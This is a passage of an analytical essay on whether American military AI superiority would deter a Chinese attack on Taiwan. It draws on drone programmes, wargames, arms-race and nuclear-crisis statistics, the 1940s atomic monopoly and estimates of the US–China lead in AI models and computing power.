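Cyber operations could disrupt an invader's communications or the loading of its ships, but the invader could also use them to black out Taiwan before the first landing. AI might improve logistics by predicting which engines will fail and sending spare parts ahead, but it can't supply weapons that nobody has built. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) concludes that the United States has run its arsenal down so far that it can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If that is right, the missile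 shortage may be raising *p* more than better software is lowering it.

### The drone defence of Taiwan

In February 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged Taiwan to prepare a "hellscape" in the strait, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. Long-range drones in the air, on the surface and under water would attack Chinese ships and aircraft far from the island. Those that survived would then face mines, short-range drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. The plan aims to deny China control of the air and sea, which would lower *p*, and to make its losses prohibitive, which would raise *C*. *Taiwan needs a 'hornet's nest' of drones to deter conflict* (Blanchard, 2026) reports that an American diplomat made the same case in July.

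Taiwan's government wants to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 sea drones by 2033. It also wants its factories to make 100,000 drones a month by 2030, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting. That would require a steep increase, since Hanacek and Richards's *The Arsenal of Autonomy* puts output at 8,000 to 10,000 a year, against a target of 180,000 a year by 2028. Export figures suggest that the industry has grown since then. Taiwan's drone exports reached $115 million in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The experts in LB.ua's summary warn that hardware won't be enough without changes in training, organization and doctrine.

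American purchases are also large and still at an early stage. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program tests companies' drones in competitions called Gauntlets and places orders with the winners. *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China* (Brest, 2026) reports orders for 30,000 drones after one competition and 60,000 after the next, at about $5,000 each. The Pentagon plans to buy about 300,000 for $1.1 billion. By late October it had received most of the first 30,000. That month Hegseth asked Congress for $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). The request came two weeks after he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command.

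Travis Metz, whose Defense Innovation Unit oversees the programme, told Brest that the forces need hundreds of thousands of drones just for training. He also wants them delivered straight to the troops, because drones stored in warehouses soon become outdated. This conflicts with the idea of storing robots for years like missiles. If Metz is right, a stockpile deters a rival only as long as someone keeps paying to replace it.

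Range is another problem. Keating, in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, estimates that drones in the Pacific need a range of nearly 2,000 nautical miles to be really useful, and at least 100 even from bases close to the fighting. A $5,000 quadcopter can't fly even the shorter distance. Small American drones would help Taiwan only if they were already there when the war began, since China would probably try to cut the island off.

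China also has choices other than invasion. The think tank's report considers a blockade, which would cut off Taiwan's trade and energy, and the seizure of a few outlying islands. Each option has its own *p*, *V* and *C*, and the defender has to make all the options unattractive. Drones that wreck landing craft near the beach may do little against coastguard ships that stop tankers far out at sea. To break a blockade, Rekstad would rely on American submarines, which no number of quadcopters could replace.

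### What recent wars show

Ukraine provides the best evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons can stop a stronger navy. It had almost no fleet, but its sea drones, combined with missiles, badly weakened Russia's position in the Black Sea. Keating notes that the combination simultaneously threatened ships and their escort helicopters. Taiwan's planners hope to do something similar in the Taiwan Strait.

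On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack five air bases deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Hanacek and Richards write that Russia lost over a third of its nuclear-capable bombers. This is close to Kyiv's early claim, but analysts using satellite images counted fewer wrecks. Even by the lower counts, cheap drones destroyed aircraft that Russia cannot easily replace.

These successes are weaker evidence for AI than for drones. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, said in a talk published as *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that people were still steering most of the drones by remote control when he visited Ukraine in 2024. Such a drone is useless once it loses its link to the pilot, so the number of drones a force has doesn't measure how many could finish an attack alone. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*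 (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) reports a tabletop experiment at RAND in which an enemy could exploit remotely operated vehicles more easily than autonomous or crewed ones. AI should therefore be most valuable where jamming is heaviest, as it would be around Taiwan.

A weapon can also be useful in combat without deterring an attack. Russia invaded in 2022 because it expected a quick victory, and Ukraine built most of its drone force afterwards. Russia kept fighting even after its fleet had pulled back and its bombers had been raided. By then it was deciding whether to continue a war, and it could no longer avoid the losses it had already suffered. The drones did deter Russian commanders from sending ships into waters where they expected to lose them. A Chinese admiral could draw the same lesson about the Taiwan Strait before a war, but he could also doubt that Taiwan's forces, which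 have never fought a large war, would use their drones as well as Ukraine's have.

### The visibility problem

A rival decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose that AI has cut the rival's real chance of success to 40 percent, but the rival doesn't see the advantage and puts its chance at 55 percent. It expects fighting to be worth 55 − 40 = 15, which is more than 10, so it attacks. The war is actually worth 40 − 40 = 0 to it on average, and the defender suffers an invasion that its superiority should have prevented. Conversely, a rival that has a 60 percent chance but believes it has 40 percent doesn't attack, so a state with poor AI has a strong incentive to exaggerate its abilities. Knowing this, the rival has reason to discount claims of superiority, including true ones.

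Older weapons are easier to display than military AI. A spy satellite can count bombers on a runway, and a government can sail an aircraft carrier past a rival's coast. Neither works for software, and the same drone may be clumsy or deadly depending on its code.

A government that reveals what its AI can do helps its rival counter it. If China learned that Taiwan's drones recognized landing ships by their outline, it could change the outline. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examine this trade-off for secret military capabilities in general. A state has to reveal a capability to impress a rival with it, but the capability may then lose its value in war. Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), discusses the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but doesn't announce it in time.

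Most earlier scholars thought that states had little incentive to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long disagree in part, finding that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. Military AI fits these conditions unevenly. A rival may defeat an image-recognition system with paint and canvas, which is a reason to keep it secret. But a state that can rewrite its software within weeks loses less by revealing it. In his January memorandum, Hegseth calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and if the Department of War could achieve that, it could be more open with less risk.

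The example shows when revealing a capability is worthwhile. Suppose a demonstration convinces the rival that its chance of winning is only 40 percent, and its engineers then find a partial countermeasure that raises the chance to 46 percent. Fighting is now worth 6, still less than 10, so deterrence holds. If they find a countermeasure that raises the chance to 55 percent, the demonstration will have deterred the rival only until then.

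A state can also show what a weapon can do without revealing how it works. An article in War on the Rocks says the United States did something like this late in the Cold War, when it chose to reveal the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft, and argues that selective disclosure can lead a rival to waste money on the wrong defences. The equivalent for AI might be an exercise in which a drone swarm sinks an old ship in view of foreign satellites. That would prove less than a stealth bomber on a runway, because observers couldn't tell whether people were steering the swarm or how it would cope with jamming.

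### Project Grant

Project Grant is Hegseth's plan to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Static postures are presumably troops and ships that stay in place, and speculation is guesswork about whether they deter a rival. The project's place among the intelligence projects suggests it is partly meant to learn what a rival believes. If so, officials would vary the pressure, perhaps by moving forces or running exercises, and use AI to study the response.

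Such a system would address the visibility problem by estimating the rival's *p* instead of advertising one's own strength. It would be difficult to build because Chinese leaders who knew that Washington was measuring their reactions could fake them, and a quiet response might mean fear, indifference or preparation.

Pressure can also make peace less valuable to a rival. In the example, a rival with a 40 percent chance of success does not attack because fighting is worth 0 and peace is worth 10. If constant pressure lowered the value of peace to −5, the rival would do better to attack. The project's designers would have to make China fear the result of a war without making peace intolerable.

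### What the wargames found

To study who backs down in a crisis, researchers ask officers and officials to play through invented ones. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. He told each team that the fictional state of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and gave it 30 minutes to draft a response. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a crewed plane for the other three, with all four people aboard killed.

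In Lin-Greenberg's seven games, all three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. One team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg considers seven games too few for statistical inference, so he also surveyed 158 American officers. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

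Lin-Greenberg thinks this can keep crises small. He points to 2015, when Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of one of its drones, but launched air strikes in Syria a month later after Turkey shot down a crewed jet. The finding is a problem for deterrence, though, because expected retaliation is part of *C*, and a rival that expects a mild response has less reason to hold its fire. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more likely to shoot drones down. According to Space Daily, he writes in his later book that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". China might, for example, harass American drones near Taiwan even if it were still afraid to invade.

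RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an exploratory wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. The game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, though replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

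That last result is a problem for the inequality, which assumes that somebody decides to attack. Two governments might each conclude that war isn't worth it and still end up in one because their machines exchanged fire before anyone could intervene. The researchers expected machines to be especially poor at recognizing attempts to calm a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* adds that planners might rely on brittle recommendations they cannot inspect. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a paper on nuclear deterrence, argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. This seems too strong for an invasion of Taiwan, which would take months to prepare and require a person's order, but more plausible for the first minutes of a clash between two drone fleets.

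All these games are early evidence about AI. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world* (January 2019) was already discussing Lin-Greenberg's results, and his players were thinking of a drone flown by a distant pilot. They were also all Americans, and Chinese officers might react differently. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which is closer to current technology, put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of language models. That comparison concerns how AI would behave as an adviser or a commander, so it cannot show whether a rival's AI would have persuaded the experts to stay out of the crisis.

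### Machines, soldiers and resolve

Putting soldiers at risk shows that a government cares about the place they are defending, and their deaths would make it hard for the government to back down. Sending machines risks fewer lives, so it may show less commitment. When Lin-Greenberg's players could choose between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft, some preferred the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times. Many teams asked to send both, using the crewed bomber to signal resolve and the uncrewed aircraft to signal capability.

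The first of two replies is that a president who can send machines is more likely to intervene. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to support using drones than crewed aircraft. A rival might see the drones as a gesture that risks little, or it might conclude that American intervention had become more likely.

The other reply is that deterrence by denial depends less on proof of resolve. Suppose China thinks it would have a 30 percent chance of taking Taiwan if the United States fought, and a 70 percent chance if it didn't. If China puts the chance of American intervention at three in four, its overall chance of success is 40 percent and an attack isn't worthwhile. If relying on machines makes Washington look less committed, and China lowers that estimate to one in four, its chance of success rises to 60 percent and an attack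 becomes worthwhile. Now suppose Taiwan's own drones and mines cut China's chance against Taiwan alone from 70 to 45 percent. An attack then isn't worthwhile even if China is certain that the United States won't intervene.

In that case, American resolve matters less because the weapons are already on the island, in the hands of people whose own country is under attack. Taiwan's resolve still matters, because a Chinese government that feared the drones might try to exhaust the island with a blockade, hoping its leaders would give up before using them.

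## Has military superiority kept the peace in the past?

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied two centuries of disputes between states to find what distinguishes those that ended in war. They have found more evidence that having enough forces in the right place keeps the peace than that overall military superiority does. Much of this research also measures whether both rivals were arming, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one has clearly won the arms race.

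### Arms races and wars

The modern argument began when Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each side's arms spending, took its rate of increase before the dispute, and multiplied the two sides' rates together. A high score was supposed to mean that both sides had been raising their spending quickly at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might well help to cause it, and he drew lessons for the SALT II missile talks then under way.

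Multiplying the rates can give a largely one-sided buildup the same score as an arms race. Two powers that each raise spending by 8 percent score 64, but so do a power that raises it by 32 percent and a rival that raises it by 2 percent. Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, a student guide to the debate, adds that Wallace never published his measure and that others could not replicate it. Wallace also split each world war into pairs of enemies and counted every pair as a separate war. Most of his evidence came from these pairs, including the Soviet Union and Japan, which went to war in 1945, years after the world war began.

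In a critique of an earlier study, Diehl (1983) recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found almost no link between arms races and war. War followed 3 of the 13 disputes that involved an arms race (23%) and 9 of the 73 that did not (12%). If arms races made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing different measures of arms races against different lists of disputes. She found a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination, and it remained when she removed the contested pairs from the world wars. The table shows one of her tests, which applies Diehl's own measure to a longer list of disputes. It also shows Miller's rerun on newer data, which defines a war as at least 1,000 deaths between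 the two sides. Miller calls his measure of military build-ups provisional.

| Study | Disputes examined | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 2,324 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

War was more common after an arms race in all four studies, though the difference in Diehl's is too small to be strong evidence. Miller notes that Wallace's critics showed he had exaggerated the link, but did not show that preparing for war brings peace. Even so, about three-quarters of the disputes in Sample's table that followed an arms race ended without a war. And 180 of the 200 wars in Miller's data happened without a mutual build-up, so avoiding arms races would not have prevented most of them.

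### The selection problem

These four studies include only cases in which a dispute had already begun, so they leave out any case in which a state's strength deterred its rival from starting one.

Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals do not arm. Twenty pairs have a dispute, and 2 of those go to war. Another 100 pairs do arm, and fear prevents 15 of the 20 disputes they would otherwise have had. The 5 pairs that still have a dispute are the most determined, and 2 of them go to war. A researcher who looks only at disputes sees that 10 percent lead to war without an arms race and 40 percent with one, and concludes that arming quadruples the risk of war. But both groups had 2 wars, and arming prevented 15 disputes.

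Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) tried to fix this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*. They identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether a dispute had occurred, so their data would include any races that kept the peace. They still found no deterrent effect. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, complained that nobody had established whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It is direct if the weapons themselves make a government readier to fight, and indirect if they do so through something else, such as a spiral of mutual fear. It is spurious if a dangerous rivalry causes both the weapons and the war. Eritrea and Ethiopia, for example, went to war in 1998 after a build-up that arguably began in 1996, according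 to Miller. The new weapons may have made them readier to fight, or both governments may have seen a war coming and bought weapons for it.

Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing rivals only with other rivals and modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation to war. That helps, but some rivalries are worse than others, and governments know things about their neighbours that no dataset records. Missing successes and shared causes both make arming look more dangerous than it is. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the raw percentages suggest, but nothing here indicates that arming reduces war.

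There is also theoretical support for arming, from a model by the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito in which some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. For example, if each side has ten missiles, a surprise attack might destroy all of the other side's, but if each has a thousand, enough will survive to retaliate. A later critique, *Arms Races and War Initiation*, found that the model's results depend on questionable assumptions about when a nuclear attack would be worthwhile and what nuclear war would be like. Even if the model is right, it supports both sides having forces that can survive an attack, which is close to the opposite of one side having superiority.

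### Does it help to be ahead?

Wallace addressed superiority more directly in a 1982 article that compared the advice to "prepare for war" with the arms-race hypothesis. If the advice is sound, disputes should escalate more often when the state that wants to change the status quo is stronger than the state defending it, or is gaining on it. He found little evidence of either pattern, while arms races were still associated with war. This test matters most to the security case, but Wallace's measure of arms races had the same faults as before, so his result is evidence against superiority but not decisive.

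Other scholars have asked whether war is more likely between equals or between states of very different strength. In 1972 J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared how evenly power was spread among the major states with the amount of war from 1820 to 1965. A more even spread was associated with less war in the nineteenth century and more war in the twentieth. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued in *The War Ledger* (1980) that the great danger comes when a challenger catches up with the leading state and overtakes it. In their small set of cases, the leading powers fought only during such transitions, and in about half of them. Later studies of pairs of states have mostly found that unequal pairs fight less.

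This is the statistical evidence that most favors superiority, but a weak state may keep the peace with a strong one by giving it what it wants. Robert Powell, a political scientist, showed in the 1990s that in a simple bargaining model the risk of war depends on whether each side's share of the benefits matches its share of the power. Suppose two states each hold 50 of 100 units of territory, and each expects that a war would leave it with 50 but do it damage worth 10 units. Neither gains by fighting. Then one acquires a technology that would let it end a war with 70. War is now worth 70 − 10 = 60 to that state, more than the 50 it holds, so the new lead has created a dispute in which the other state must give up at least 10 units or face an attack. Defenders of American superiority can reply that the United States doesn't want to take anything from China, but Bacevich feared that a superior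 state would come to want more.

### Forces on the spot

In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett studied a situation much closer to Taiwan's, in which one state threatens to attack another and a third state tries to protect the target. The protector succeeded in 31 of the 54 cases they found between 1900 and 1980, or 57 percent. Protectors succeeded most often when they had close economic and political ties with the target. Having more forces near the scene also helped, but nuclear weapons made little difference.

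In a 1988 follow-up, Huth divided the balance of forces by how soon they could fight. Deterrence was more likely to succeed when the protector had troops that could fight at the outset or soon afterwards. The strength it could mobilize in a long war had no clear effect. An attacker who hopes for a quick victory has little reason to worry about forces that would take years to build.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later went through the same list and accepted only a small minority of the cases. In many of the others, they argued, the supposed attacker had never meant to attack or the supposed protector had never tried to stop it. Successes are hard to count because a threat that deters an attack looks the same afterwards as a threat made to someone who had no plans to attack. The percentages are therefore unreliable, but the finding about local forces also makes sense without them,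 because those forces determine whether a quick attack will work. The finding suggests that drones already on Taiwan would deter an attack better than a general American lead in AI.

### The dispute over nuclear superiority

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies that seemed to contradict each other. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. The result held after he controlled for conventional forces and for which states got into nuclear crises. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter, puts the superior side's chance of achieving its basic goals at over ten times the inferior side's.

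Kroenig argues that superiority helps a state because it makes the state more willing to run risks. Suppose both sides value the prize at 10 units, and a nuclear war would do 100 units of damage to the superior side and 200 to the inferior side. The superior side can then accept up to a 10 percent risk of war, and the inferior side only 5 percent, so the inferior side should back down first. But if the prize is worth 30 units to the inferior side, it can accept a 15 percent risk and hold out longer. Kroenig also found some evidence that the stakes matter in this way.

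Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face force. Demands from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a coercive threat works when the state making it can use its weapons to seize what is in dispute, or to punish the target with few bad consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons allow neither. They accept that nuclear weapons may still be useful for deterrence.

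The two studies measured different things. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones and counted a state as the winner if it achieved its goals, which can include keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that had none, and counted only whether a demand worked. A larger arsenal could help a state stand firm against a nuclear rival even if no arsenal helps it win concessions from a country that doesn't believe it would be bombed. This distinction matters for AI because supporters of military superiority promise deterrence, where the two studies are easier to reconcile.

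The findings also depend on how researchers code the cases. Kroenig entered each confrontation twice, once from each side, so his 52 entries describe 26 pairs of opponents, several of them from the same crisis. Nuclear threats are seldom explicit, and *Standoffs*, a later chapter by Sechser and Fuhrmann, notes the common argument that the weapons exert pressure even when nobody mentions them. Researchers therefore have to decide when a nuclear threat was present. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow several logics, which helps explain why the findings change with the choice of cases and codes.

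The selection problem also applies here. According to *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), states that expect to lose a confrontation tend to give way early, so those still in a crisis as it escalates are likely to be well matched in power and commitment. Comparing only the states that remain will miss much of what power achieved earlier. An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva uses a hypothetical example to show how success rates can mislead. In 500 crises, strong states demand 90 percent of what is in dispute, and in another 500, weak states demand 30 percent. Half of the demands in each set succeed. The success rates are equal, but the strong states gain 45 percent on average and the weak states 15 percent.

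Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev responded to the 2013 articles with a paper titled *Survivability Not Superiority*. On the view expressed in that title, a state needs weapons that would survive an attack, and two rivals can both have them at once. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, however, recounts recent scholarship finding that governments have constantly tried to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages and make their rivals' forces less survivable. This is good evidence that leaders care about superiority, but weaker evidence that they are right to. It also suggests that rivals work to remove a lead.

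### The American atomic monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. If superiority in a single technology can deter a peer competitor, it should have deterred the Soviet Union during those four years.

On 24 June 1948, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany and held more than two million people. President Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but he did not threaten to use the atomic bomb, and the planes had not been modified to carry it. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs, and each took a team of specialists many hours to assemble. Meanwhile, American and British aircraft flew food and coal into the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

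The American atomic monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948. He chose a form of pressure that was too mild to justify an atomic attack and left the Americans to decide whether to shoot first. But his forces did not shoot down the transport planes, though they could have, and the Red Army, far larger than the Western armies in Germany, did not march into the western sectors. The monopoly may have restrained him, but he may equally have been unwilling to start any war with the United States three years after the last one had killed more than 20 million Soviet people. The technological monopoly did not prevent serious coercion, and we cannot know whether it prevented something worse. The airlift, a form of denial that did not depend on nuclear weapons, eventually defeated the blockade.

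The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe, including through the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. It also gave Stalin an urgent reason to build a bomb, and American intelligence misjudged how soon he would succeed, giving mid-1953 as the most likely date only weeks before the first Soviet test. Several prominent people in the West argued for using the bomb, or threatening to, before the monopoly ended. Truman refused, which supports the view that a superior state can restrain itself.

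American nuclear superiority did not prevent North Korea from invading the South in June 1950, with Stalin's approval. The United States had hundreds of atomic bombs by then, and the Soviet Union had a handful. But most American troops had left Korea the year before, and the US government had given little sign that it would fight for the South. The invasion fits Huth's finding about local forces better than the idea that the side with the best technology will be left in peace.

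### Rearming too late

Advocates of strength usually prefer the example of the 1930s. From 1919 to 1932, the British government planned its forces assuming it would fight no major war for ten years. Hitler rearmed openly from 1935. When he demanded part of Czechoslovakia in September 1938, Britain's military chiefs advised that the country was not ready for war, which helped persuade Chamberlain to concede the territory. By February 1939 Chamberlain was defending a policy of "peace through strength", but it came too late to prevent the war that began that September.

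The example does show that weakness can invite aggression and narrow a government's choices, but it is weaker evidence that superiority keeps the peace. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which treaties required Germany to keep demilitarized. France had the stronger army but took no military action. In May 1940 the Allies had at least as many tanks in the west as the Germans, but France fell in six weeks because Germany used its tanks better. The democracies of the 1930s needed enough force and the will to use it early, and without that will even a marked lead over Germany would not have helped.

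Rearmament also affected Hitler's timing. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany would have to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries were rearming and its relative strength would decline after that. This is the logic of preventive war, and it means that late rearmament complicates the case for peace through strength. Failing to arm against a ruler bent on expansion was dangerous, but so was the period when his rivals were catching up. In terms of the previous section's formula, Hitler valued conquest so highly, and waiting so little, that perhaps only overwhelming force would have stopped him.

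Few rulers are like Hitler. Supporters of arms control will point instead to 1914, when the great powers went to war despite having armed for years. Neither case is a fair sample, because people remember wars that followed a failure of deterrence and not wars that never happened.

### From warheads to software

Most of the evidence above concerns weapons, soldiers and budgets, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads through many activities, as steam and electricity did. Miller himself warns that theories based on ships, or even nuclear weapons, may not fit the present, and that an arms race today would not show up only in spending or manpower.

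Nuclear weapons are a particularly poor guide to military AI. A few bombs that can survive an attack are enough to destroy a capital whatever the enemy owns, so a state can reach a point at which more of them add little. AI has no obvious point like this, because its value depends on the drones, missiles and commanders that use it. A rival's better software might therefore still matter long after extra warheads had stopped making a difference, so superiority could be worth more in AI than in nuclear arms. But an AI lead does not frighten rivals merely by existing, as the bomb does, and even the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

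The studies of parity may apply somewhat better to AI. Many of them measure a state's power with an index that includes energy use and iron and steel output as well as soldiers, so they capture some of the effect of earlier general-purpose technologies. But the advantages from those technologies built up over decades and covered a whole economy. A lead of some months in AI is unlikely to make the United States preponderant over China in Organski and Kugler's sense.

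It also matters whether a technology helps attackers or defenders. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds the evidence that offensive advantages cause war "decidedly mixed". The major powers have not fought one another since nuclear weapons arrived, and neighbours fight far more often than distant states. Both facts support the idea, because nuclear weapons and distance favour the defender. AI can help forces either hide or find each other, so nobody can yet say whether it favours attackers or defenders, and the question cannot be settled from history.

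Huth's finding about local forces applies most readily to AI, because it depends on the attacker's hopes of a quick win rather than on any particular weapon. It implies that AI deters when it is built into equipment that can fight in the first days of a war. The studies of arms races apply less directly, but the United States and China are strategic rivals of the kind that Gibler and his colleagues examined, and arming did not make such rivals safer. A defender of the security case has to explain why AI would be an exception.

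## How large is any AI lead, and how long could it last?

The security case depends on a lead that a state can win and keep. A country can lead in AI by having the best models, the most computing power, the armed forces that make the most use of AI, or the factories that build the most and best drones. The United States is several months ahead of China in models and far ahead in computing power, but American officials have judged that China is ahead in combat drones. No published data show whose armed forces use AI better.

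### The lead in models

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in time. They take a new Chinese model, find the first American model that scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many tests of ability. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

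Other estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest closed models are available only through their developers. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the gap between the two types roughly indicates the gap between the countries. Epoch AI estimated the gap between open and closed models in May 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested particular Chinese models, as has the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent cyber estimate, from October.

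| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
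| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

None of these estimates measures military ability. AISI gave the models it tested 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. It also had them attack simulated networks with no active defenders. On a 32-step attack against a fictional company, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything except cyber. Epoch's index is broader, but a high score doesn't mean a model can steer a drone through jamming.

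A lag can also make the leader look closer than it is. Epoch's average gap of four months counts from when a closed model first reached the open model's score. That gap was worth eight points on Epoch's index, and OpenAI took more than eight months to advance about that far, from the release of GPT-5 to that of GPT-5.5.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests the company chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's. It scored 90 percent on a public science exam, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, also finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half. It adds that companies hosting Chinese models for private tests may have run them badly, which would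 exaggerate the gap.

The smallest estimates come from comparing how well users like each model's answers. MeriTalk reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a similar figure. Stanford's number comes from Arena, a website where people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such scores, a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. The American model therefore has a slight edge in pleasing users, who seldom ask for anything that only the best model can do.

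The lead has varied but not disappeared. AISI measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, wider than this year's. But a later test by both institutes found Moonshot's Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the general gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its rules on renting chips and its companies get better at stopping rivals from copying their models. Both China and American laboratories may also have strong models that they haven't released.

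### The lead in computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, puts it at roughly 16 to 1. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

It may seem odd that 16 times the computing power buys a lead of only about six months. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that it would be worth about 13 months if Chinese laboratories did not copy American models, and that copying recovers about half of that. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same, it adds 13 ÷ 4, or about three and a quarter months. For an advantage of *R* to one, the lead in months would be

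3.25 × log₂ *R*

By this rule, doubling the American advantage to 32 to one would add only about three months. A two-year lead would require an advantage of about 170 to one, even with no copying. The estimate is second-hand and the rule is crude, but they show why chip controls produce a modest lead in models.

A lead in computing power is also useful in itself, because the country with more chips can run more copies of a model for spies, engineers or drone designers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that this was America's real advantage, since Chinese models would probably catch up that year, though on Epoch's index they didn't.

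Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other strengths can't make up for its shortage of chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run inefficient chips but doesn't give it more chips. Its talented researchers often stay abroad. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

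### Distillation and chip controls

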